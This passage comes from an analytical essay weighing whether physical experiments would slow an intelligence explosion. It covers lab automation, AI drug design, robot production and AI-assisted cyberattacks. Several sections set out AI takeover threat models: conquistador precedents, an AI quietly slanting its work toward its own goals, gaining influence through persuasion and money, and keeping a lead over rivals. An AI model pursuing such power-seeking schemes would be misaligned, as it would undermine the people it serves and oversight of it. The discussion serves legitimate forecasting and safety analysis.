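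The first estimate isn't secure either. It stays above 1 when they leave out 2024, use only DeepMind's data or start in 2020, though starting in 2020 lowers it to 1.49. But when they calculate the price of computing power differently, it drops to 0.89. They call all these results qualitatively similar, which seems generous, because 1 is the dividing line in their own theory.

Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion in Whitfill and Wu's strict sense. Above 1, an explosion is possible as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. Below 1, it could happen only if each improvement made the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could have set it off by themselves. But even below 1, the ceiling on research effort can be very high. In the example above, an elasticity of 0.89 would still let unlimited labour multiply research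 effort about 273 times.

The figures also come from a period when people did nearly all the work and the workforce grew gradually, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if the amount of labour suddenly rose a hundredfold. Later theoretical work separates the possible shortages more carefully. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power AI companies use for experiments from what they use to train new models and run AI researchers, and also allows for shortages of human labour and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how AI takes over tasks that only people could do before, and leaves the shortage of computing power for experiments to future research.

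### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organization did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median member of the research staff was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth.

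Three eight-hour days make 24 hours, so the figure of 3.1 amounts to roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock, rather than three extra colleagues. It measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly objects that OpenAI hasn't shown a 3.1-fold increase in scientific output.

The number of experiments is more relevant to the bottleneck. OpenAI says that in August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since it began counting in January 2025, but it doesn't publish the number. The rise coincided with greater use of coding agents, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so its figures can't separate the effects of the two.

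People still did the parts of the job that agents found hardest. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the least automated tasks to take up more of its researchers' time and limit further progress, as Amdahl's law predicts. It also says computing power may become a more important limit as other limits ease.

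On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers, after early tests suggested that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59%, but growth in experiments with other models offset about 85% of the drop. Apparently researchers had plenty of other experiments ready to run. One week at one company is thin evidence, but this is what one would expect if researchers already had more ideas than computing power to test them.

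A shortage of chips is easier to fix than the slow pace of an animal experiment. A company that buys twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, and can often finish a large one sooner by spreading it over more machines. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so an AI that had run out of useful small experiments would have to wait for that construction.

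## What happens when AI runs physical experiments

AI and robots now do some laboratory tasks dozens of times as fast as people working by hand, but whole research projects have sped up much less. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies published up to March 2025 and estimated that the AI of that time could make biomedical research about twice as fast. They think far more advanced systems might do mental tasks 100 times as fast as people do now, and physical tasks 25 times as fast.

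The team found 20 reported speedups in 16 publications. Most were either below 3x or much higher, above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for mental ones. The team took 2x from the lower group as the gain that ordinary laboratories could expect soon, and 25x and 100x from the upper group as possible ceilings. These ceilings are based on the team's supposition that AI might one day reach on every task the kind of speedups reported for a few well-chosen ones, not on a law of nature.

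### From single tasks to whole projects

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, half of it mental work and half laboratory work. At the higher speeds, the mental work would take half a week and the laboratory work two weeks. The whole project would take 2.5 weeks, which is 40 times as fast.

Now suppose that mice need ten of the 100 weeks to grow, and that the other 90 weeks are split equally between the two kinds of work. Those 90 weeks shrink to 2.25, but the mice still need ten weeks. The project takes 12.25 weeks, so it is only about 8 times as fast. This is another example of Amdahl's law, because the time the mice need to grow can't be shortened and so limits how much faster the whole project can go.

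Hebenstreit and colleagues give a similar example of a three-year project, with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are taken up by biological processes that can't be sped up. The table shows how many months the project would take with different speedups.

| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2 times as fast | Laboratory work 25 times as fast |
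|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Mental work 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Mental work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Much faster thinking alone would cut the project to about a third of its original length, while with much better robots alone it would still take more than two years. So in this example thinking is the larger obstacle at first, as Bostrom would expect. With both improvements, the project would take 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time, and three of those months would be spent waiting for biological processes.

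The "mental" work also includes a lot of waiting for other people. Ethics committees take 50 to 138 days on average to approve a study. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review. An AI could use a discovery without publishing it first.

The calculation assumes that AI would run the same experiments as people, only faster. The team deliberately left out the possibility that AI could replace experiments with simulations, or choose them so well that it needed fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most of the gain to come from those changes, so the speedup they have in mind could exceed the tenfold figure. But if biology fixed 24 of the 36 months, as it might in a study of ageing, even the highest speeds would make the project only about 1.5 times as fast.

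### What the fastest cases measured

| Task | Usual time | Time with AI or automation | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300 |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | About 344 days | 8 days | About 40 |
| Sintering a material (heating powder until it fuses) | 2–6 hours | 10 minutes | 12–36 |
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
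| Engineering a protein | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 |

The 688 experiments show how much a speedup depends on the comparison. The robot handled 16 samples at a time and worked day and night, while the estimate for a person is based on doing one experiment after another, at half a day each. A chemist who could also handle 16 samples in half a day would need 43 batches and finish in about 22 days, which would make the robot less than three times as fast. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that robots gain mainly from working in parallel and without breaks. But 43 batches in eight days is impressive, because a program used the results so far to choose each new batch. Many human laboratories would take months to get through that many serial rounds.

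Sintering is different because the process itself became faster. The time a laboratory process takes is therefore not always fixed, even where people have assumed it was.

The protein project took six months, partly because samples had to be shipped between sites. Its researchers thought better planning could have cut that to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. An AI could improve the shipping and scheduling, which caused much of the delay, without knowing any more biology.

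One commercial laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers claims to produce publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months. By its own figures, its customers still take a year to publish, compared with almost two years before. A 90-fold speedup in one part of the work has therefore only about doubled the pace of the whole.

### The doubts of eight researchers

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led studies published in prominent journals. Those studies took an average of six years, and mental tasks took up 73% of the time. The researchers then judged whether the hundredfold and 25-fold speedups were plausible for their own projects.

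All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the figure was too high. Seven of the eight said the same about running experiments, and seven about coming up with hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in paperwork, and half found a hundredfold speedup plausible for writing up results. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit.

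One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another had to wait three months to measure the effect of a treatment. These are strong objections because they apply to any mind, however clever. The doubts about hypotheses and experimental design are weaker evidence, because they are eight biology experts' predictions of how well a future AI would think. AI has since found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. Good ideas in biology may be harder for AI to find than proofs, but a career in biology doesn't make someone a reliable judge of that.

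### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out in a loop. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 directed experiments for six months at a Boston laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria. GPT-5 wrote recipes for plates with 384 wells each. Robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed in each well. GPT-5 then analysed the results and wrote the next batch of recipes. After six rounds and almost 30,000 recipes, the best one made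 the protein for $422 a gram. The previous record, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, was $698.

The reactions took up about 3% of the six months, since six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days. But the robots also had to process 480 plates, and people had to prepare ingredients and fix problems. In the first round, identical wells often gave very different results, and Ginkgo's staff had to change several ingredients so that the machines could dispense them accurately. The last three rounds took two months, half as long as the first three. Most of the delay in this project therefore came from problems that more robots and better organization could reduce.

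GPT-5's own contribution is harder to judge. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but before that round the team had given GPT-5 access to the internet, data-analysis software and the Stanford paper, and had also improved the DNA and the lysate. Because these changes came together, we can't tell from the results which mattered most.

GPT-5 also had no part in one of the largest savings. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe. Ginkgo's robots put the same amount of each into every well, using a sixth less lysate and about 40% less DNA than the Stanford recipe. These reductions account for most of the fall in the cost of a litre of mixture, from $1,676 to about $1,280. GPT-5 still had to find chemicals that gave a good yield with less lysate, and the yield rose by 27%. But the staff's better lysate may also have helped raise the yield.

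GPT-5 did show some judgement. Before it had seen the Stanford paper, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients that had made the Stanford recipe a success. Only two of its 480 plates had serious design errors. One of them contained only two sugars because GPT-5 had made a mistake in converting units. People wrote all the robots' protocols, bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 asked for, and did some of the follow-up tests by hand. Buntz (2026) credits both the scientists and GPT-5 in the title, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, which seems fair.

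According to 张's *AI杀入科学家“主场”*, a Chinese article about a contest that grew out of the dispute, Jewett objected that Ginkgo's robots had run about 30,000 experiments, while his students had done 1,231 by hand. He wanted to know whether people or AI agents would find the better recipe if both could use robots. His objection is a good one, because someone who can test 24 times as many mixtures will often find a better one without better judgement.

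Ginkgo had planned to settle the question by pitting a top scientist against OpenAI's latest models, as The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest* reports. Shortly before the first round in September 2026, the company opened the contest to any scientist. In the new contest, due to run from mid-October to the end of the year, robots will make three different proteins from each team's recipes. It should be a fairer test of judgement, because the human teams no longer have to do the experiments by hand.

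The winning recipes may not be useful for much else. When the team tried one of the best on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that people still had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients.

Still, drug companies are starting to buy such laboratories. *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* (Chowdhry) reports that Novo, which had previously hired Ginkgo to do research, is now having it build an autonomous laboratory at Novo's own site in Massachusetts. In *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty says AI has already changed how she practises science. But her company sells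 the robots, so Novo's decision to buy from Ginkgo again is better evidence that they are useful than her statement is.

### AI-designed drugs

AI has shortened the first stage of drug development. Many modern drugs work by latching onto a particular protein in the body. Designing a small protein that does this, called a binder, used to take months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models had 48 hours to design binders for several targets at once, with up to 12,500 hours of computing on specialized chips (about 260 chips running the whole time). Some of the binders worked, and on some targets they beat designs by human experts, but a good binder is only a starting point for a drug.

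Insilico Medicine has taken an AI-designed drug much further. The drug, rentosertib, is meant to treat pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company reported taking 18 months to get from the start of discovery to a compound ready for formal safety studies. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare this with a usual time of at least five or six years.

The trials in patients went at a more ordinary pace. In one, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks in 2023 and 2024. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air on average than at the start, and patients on the placebo slightly less. This is encouraging, but pulmonary fibrosis gets worse over years, so only longer and larger trials can show whether the drug helps people live longer. Designing the molecule faster doesn't shorten those trials.

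If the later stages take eight years, cutting the first stage from 5.5 years to 1.5 would reduce the total from 13.5 years to 9.5, making the process only 1.4 times as fast. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a theoretical paper on how much human effort AI can save, Liang (2026) imagines a more extreme case in which an AI designs a perfect drug in seconds but the trials still take years. They probably would for diseases that progress slowly, though a drug that worked extremely well would need fewer patients and fewer attempts.

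Reducing the number of failed trials might save more than shortening the design stage. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug works. That is roughly the usual rate, but the figure is very uncertain because only ten drugs had got that far. If better AI raised it to 80%, companies would need half as many second-stage trials for each success, even if every trial took as long as before. The early figures suggest that AI was already good at designing safe molecules but no better than people at working out which part of a disease to attack.

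### An enzyme system with no known function

Anthropic's search for new enzymes, which used about 950 Claude agents and took 21 hours, shows how fast the computer part of biology can now be. If the agents all worked the whole time, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work, about ten years for one full-time researcher. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent spotted repeated stretches of DNA by eye, which led to an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave only high-level direction.

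In early October 2026, about two weeks after the announcement, the system's function was still unknown. Bassi notes that it might have no use in biology. Anthropic has its own laboratory for testing such ideas, but a test there takes as long as the cells and molecules require. Two weeks is too short to conclude that the laboratory work is going slowly.

A dispute soon arose over who deserved the credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that Claude had not learned from users' conversations and that its biology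 team had no access to them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mestre says his doctoral work described the pattern first (Recul, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*, 2026).

If Mestre is right about the guidance, the discovery is weaker evidence that AI can decide for itself what is worth looking for, but still good evidence that it can search quickly. If the Copenhagen team found the same system first, the agents' main advantage was speed.

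### Robots and skilled hands

Much laboratory skill is tacit. In *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who do hands-on science explained why they seldom use AI for the physical parts of their work. Nuclear fusion researchers handle delicate fuel capsules partly by feel, a skill that can't be fully learned from text. Neuroscientists who implant sensors in rodents' brains don't want to risk an AI's mistake during surgery. A biochemist hurrying between sterile workspaces to keep cells alive has trouble using a computer at all.

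These are opinions about existing tools, mostly chatbots, and about half of the participants used AI only occasionally. Some also liked doing the work themselves. Their accounts explain convincingly why the work is difficult, but they can't show how soon a machine could learn to do it.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of AI advice with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This result would be expected if practice matters more than instructions. However, AI models have improved greatly since then, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit.

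Robots might eventually make human skill less necessary. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reported that a humanoid robot running the company's models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably so far. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

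Packing car parts is easier than most laboratory work, and a laboratory procedure can have many steps. A robot that did each step correctly 96% of the time would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 44% of the time. Liang calculates that a robot with 99% reliability at each step would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To do long procedures dependably, a robot would have to notice and correct its own mistakes, as people do, or become far more reliable at each step.

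Ginkgo avoided much of this difficulty by redesigning the work for machines, so its robots don't have to use a pipette as a person would. Each cart holds a single instrument, and mechanical arms and a track carry standard plates from one cart to the next. This suits experiments that fit into the plates' tiny wells, including a great deal of chemistry and cell biology. Brain surgery on a mouse can't be done in a well, so neuroscientists will probably keep doing it by hand for some time.

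## Whether gaining an advantage needs new experiments

An AI might become powerful without discovering much. It could use what people already know and gain money or influence in ways that need no new science. It would also only have to stay ahead of its rivals, who would have to wait for their experiments too. Sceptics have replies to each of these points, of varying strength.

### Knowledge that people have already collected

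The first farmers had no written record of earlier attempts to grow wheat. An AI trained on most of what people have published starts with the results of several centuries of systematic experiments, including some that took decades. If early humans spent the long delay learning things that are now in textbooks, an AI doesn't have to repeat that work.

Grace largely accepts this. She meant her story of Alice and Bob to show that the usual argument is wrong about where human power comes from. But she concedes that the mistake may make little difference to the argument's conclusion, because she expects AI to use shared knowledge better than people do.

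Her doubts are about tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living among others or inherit in objects with other people's thinking built into them. The owner of a factory benefits from everything its builders worked out, even if neither the owner nor anyone on the internet could explain it all. Grace thinks AI systems could probably learn from these sources too if people gave them the same opportunities as humans. An AI that could buy the factory and hire its engineers would not need to rediscover what they know, so these doubts are largely about what society will let an AI do.

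This concern is serious because access to the right books has never been enough. Much of what a poor country would need to know to build a reliable electricity grid has been in print for decades, but many poor countries still don't have one. They also need money, skilled workers and working institutions.

Inherited knowledge doesn't automatically put an AI ahead of people either, since people have the same libraries and can use AI to search them. Grace points out that an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, when artists had image generators. She expects an agent's advantage over a person with equally good tools to be largest in brief, fast-moving tasks, since the few seconds it takes to pick up a calculator hardly matter in a big, one-off decision.

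### Money, persuasion, software and workers

An AI could gain an advantage without discovering anything new about nature. It could earn money by doing ordinary office work cheaply, persuade people in conversation, find mistakes in software, or organize workers better than their current managers do.

Wartime production shows how much power a country can gain by redirecting resources it already has. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from Epoch AI, compares several such cases. American output of fighter planes grew by about 25% a year before mobilization for the Second World War and nearly tripled each year afterwards. Engineers also improved the planes, but the increase came mainly from moving people, money and factories into the work. But the government could order companies to do this, while an AI would have to pay or persuade them.

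Grace expects people to own most AI systems and keep what those systems earn, so a million copies of an AI could make a company very rich without gaining anything for themselves. They could still gain some influence by slipping it into their work, for instance by wording an advertisement to slightly favour their own goals. The people who control AI may therefore be the first to gain a large advantage from it.

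The best recent evidence of advantage without new science comes from computer security. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) describe a sharp rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes their finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents' tools also did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. A mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

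Attackers rely on trial and error to break into software, but they usually learn immediately whether an attempt worked. In that respect, breaking into software is closer to playing Go than to testing a drug.

The finding has limits as evidence about seizing power. Criminals and state-backed groups carried out these attacks, not AI systems with plans of their own, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it has seen. Breaking into many organizations also gives an attacker far less power than ruling them would. But the description of AI-assisted attacks as nothing new may soon be out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC spoke of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

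### A lead over rivals who are also waiting

Slow experiments delay every competitor, so they don't prevent one from getting far ahead of another, and they can even lengthen its lead. Suppose one laboratory needs five rounds of experiments, one after another, to develop a new material, and its rival, which chooses its experiments less well, needs ten. The better laboratory finishes five days earlier if each round takes a day, and two and a half years earlier if each round takes six months.

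Luuk's simulation has the same feature. The superintelligent agent finished about 80 time units before the regular one in the digital world and about 7,800 before it in the physical world. The slower pace of the physical world would therefore do little to reassure a government worried about a rival's AI.

A lead is worth less if rivals can copy the result. The slower laboratory might buy a sample of the new material, analyse it and skip most of its remaining rounds of experiments. If both laboratories choose their experiments equally well, the one that starts six months earlier finishes six months earlier, however long the tests take.

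The value of a lead also depends on the task. Grace notes that designers could never make forks twice as good, because forks already do nearly everything people want them to do. In a competition, extra skill keeps helping as long as the opponent is trying to win, because the result depends on who is better. This supports the idea that a modest advantage could be enough. But Grace also expects opponents to adapt. People would learn to resist much better advertisements, and a brilliant AI prosecutor would face a brilliant AI defence lawyer.

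### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, looked for historical evidence that a small lead can be enough. His March 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three conquests by small European forces in the early sixteenth century.

| Commander | European force | What happened | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
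| Hernán Cortés | About 500 in 1519, about 1,000 by 1521 | Conquered the Aztec empire, with several million people, in about two years | Smallpox spread during the war |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | Captured the Inca emperor and soon took the capital; Spanish control was complete only in 1572 | An epidemic came before the invasion |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 | Not a factor |

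None of the three conquerors needed new science during his campaign. The Spanish had better weapons and armour than the Aztecs and Incas, but not overwhelmingly better, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed. The conquerors fought among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need "god-like" technology to take over the world. It might not need any new physical technology if it had better software and was good enough at strategy and persuasion.

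Kokotajlo doesn't think that technology alone explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the conquests also depended on cunning in diplomacy and war, which the Europeans had acquired through experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for more than a century.

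This explanation helps the sceptics, because it means that people had learned how to conquer through several generations of trial and error. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might substitute for experience. That may be right, but the conquistadors' success isn't evidence for it, since nobody supposes they were more intelligent than the people they conquered.

Matthew Barnett made the main criticism in the comments on the essay, arguing that the Spanish conquests succeeded mostly because of disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, setting off a civil war over the succession. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas, who, unlike Africans, lacked immunity to Old World diseases.

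Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He added that even if an epidemic had killed 90% of the Aztecs and Incas, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards about a thousand to one. Barnett answered that a society which loses that many people doesn't carry on at a tenth of its former strength, because its chain of command collapses, the sick need care and crops go unharvested.

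The order of events in Mexico partly supports each of them. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found important allies before smallpox became a factor, as Kokotajlo says. But the Aztecs had also driven him out of their capital, inflicting heavy losses, and he captured it only after the epidemic. Afonso's example supports Kokotajlo better on disease but less well on scale, because Afonso held ports rather than empires and had more support from home.

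Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He isn't a historian, and neither were the forum readers who argued with him, so the dispute isn't settled scholarship.

Barnett agreed that small groups with little military advantage can sometimes take over large areas, but he denied that a small advantage is often enough by itself. The conquests are good evidence that such takeovers can happen, and they refute the claim that rapid conquest always requires new inventions, but they are poor evidence that a small advantage is often enough.

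The small size of the European forces is also misleading, because Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies by the final assault on the Aztec capital. Spaniards made up only about 1% of his army, and the two sides may have been roughly equal in number. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (June 2020), Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a newcomer starts small and never has to defeat everyone at once. He had suggested in the earlier essay that the contest over AI might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, with the advisers ending up in charge.

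One reader of the talk proposed that once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer. The richest people's businesses can grow to the size of the world market, even though their owners aren't a million times cleverer or luckier than everyone else. If this is right, a fairly small difference between two AI systems could lead to a very large difference in power. Another reader objected that local peoples were using the Spaniards against old enemies, and that the Spaniards left most local rulers in place for years. Full control took much longer than victory in battle, and the last native rebellion in Mexico didn't end until 1933.

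Three famous successes could also be a biased sample. Kokotajlo answers that he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar case from the same period, and then found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. But when asked about failures after the talk, he estimated that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or otherwise met disaster. The same thing nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

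### Learning to influence people

Sceptics can reply that acting on a society is itself a series of experiments. An AI could talk to a million people at once and find out within an hour which opening remarks kept them talking, but it would have to wait a year to find out whether they still trusted it after a year. Grace thinks human behaviour may not be much more predictable to an AI than it is to people, in which case complicated schemes would soon run into events nobody had planned for. Cortés succeeded by improvising, but he needed two years and nearly lost.

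An AI's early failures might also reveal it, as *Limits to Learning* predicts. The attacks the NCSC describes fit that prediction, since Martin reports that they are "noisy" and easy to detect. The NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier. Noticing an attack also doesn't necessarily stop it. Many of the victims had left well-known weaknesses unrepaired, and the number of attacks rose even though defenders could see them coming.

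A warning helps only people who hear it and act on it. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with much the same trick that Cortés had used on the Aztec emperor thirteen years earlier. It apparently worked again because no news of the first capture had reached the Incas. News travels much better now, which favours the sceptics. If an AI tried a scheme that had already failed for another AI elsewhere, the people it faced would probably have read about the first attempt.

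Sceptics also point out that a hostile AI's rivals would have AI too. If most AI systems were doing the work people had given them, a few that wanted power would be competing against most of the world's AI labour as well as against humans. Grace therefore thinks it matters how much AI labour there is and what share of it goes into seeking power, and the usual argument doesn't address either.

But rivals can't always use their AI as freely as an attacker can. In September 2026 the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that defenders couldn't, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Automated defences were not yet reliable enough to be left in charge. Software makers were then repairing flaws at a record rate, and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, but the NCSC reported one two months later. So equally good AI on both sides doesn't guarantee a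 balance, at least in the short run.

### How fast factories and robots could multiply

An AI that gained power through money and persuasion would still depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips. To do without those people, or to out-produce a rival country, it would need a great many robots. These can't be copied in seconds like software, because each one has to be built.

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been growing.

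| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for annual production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

The dramatic figure for humanoids is unreliable because production started from almost nothing. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, since the machines can't do much useful work.

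Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them soars at the end of 2027. A new factory would take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's current output of the scarcest types of reducer, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year.

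Denain and Rivière think that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If 10 million humanoids worked around the clock and were each as productive per hour as a person, they would do the work of about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, or a little over 1% of the world's workforce. That is a lot of labour to add in a year, but humans would still be needed.

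These estimates assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't help build more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, drops both assumptions. He assumes AI that can do all the mental work people do, including controlling robots, but no other new technology.

A made-up example shows why growth could then be so fast. Suppose that each year, machines worth $100 produce $80 of goods and $14 of machinery wears out. If people consume $64 of the output and spend $14 replacing worn-out machines, $2 is left for new ones. The economy grows by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. If all the output went into machines instead, the stock would grow by $66 in the first year and double in about 16 months. People can't do this today because there would be no one to operate the extra machines, but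 an economy that could manufacture its own workers wouldn't have that problem.

Binder does the calculation using US government figures on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Avoiding fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years. He also argues that even if robots could never do one task in twenty, people could leave the other nineteen to them, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers.

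The start would be much slower, because few of the necessary robots and automated factories exist. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. These estimates are broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's, despite the different assumptions.

The calculation requires no new science, but putting it into practice would still take a good deal of trial and error. The government's figures describe industries that already work, and nobody has yet built automated versions of most of them. A new production line needs testing and adjustment before it runs well, as Ginkgo's staff found with their robots. An AI that learned ten times as much from each robot it built would reach a given level of efficiency after a tenth as many robots. If total production to date were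 doubling every year, that would save a little over three years. Better learning would therefore help a great deal, but the AI would still have to build things and see how they worked.

Industrial growth can turn a lead in time into a lead in size. If two countries start with equal industries and both double their output every *D* years, then one that starts *L* years earlier will be ahead by a factor of

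$$2^{L/D}$$

In Binder's example, a two-year head start with output doubling every year leads to four times the rival's production. If output doubles every two years, the same head start gives only twice the production, and a six-month head start with yearly doubling gives about 1.4 times. These figures are too high for the early years, when growth is slow. Even with yearly doubling, a country with a tenth of its rival's industry would need a head start of more than three years just to catch up. It would also have trouble hiding what it was doing, since by Denain and Rivière's figures, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory floor.
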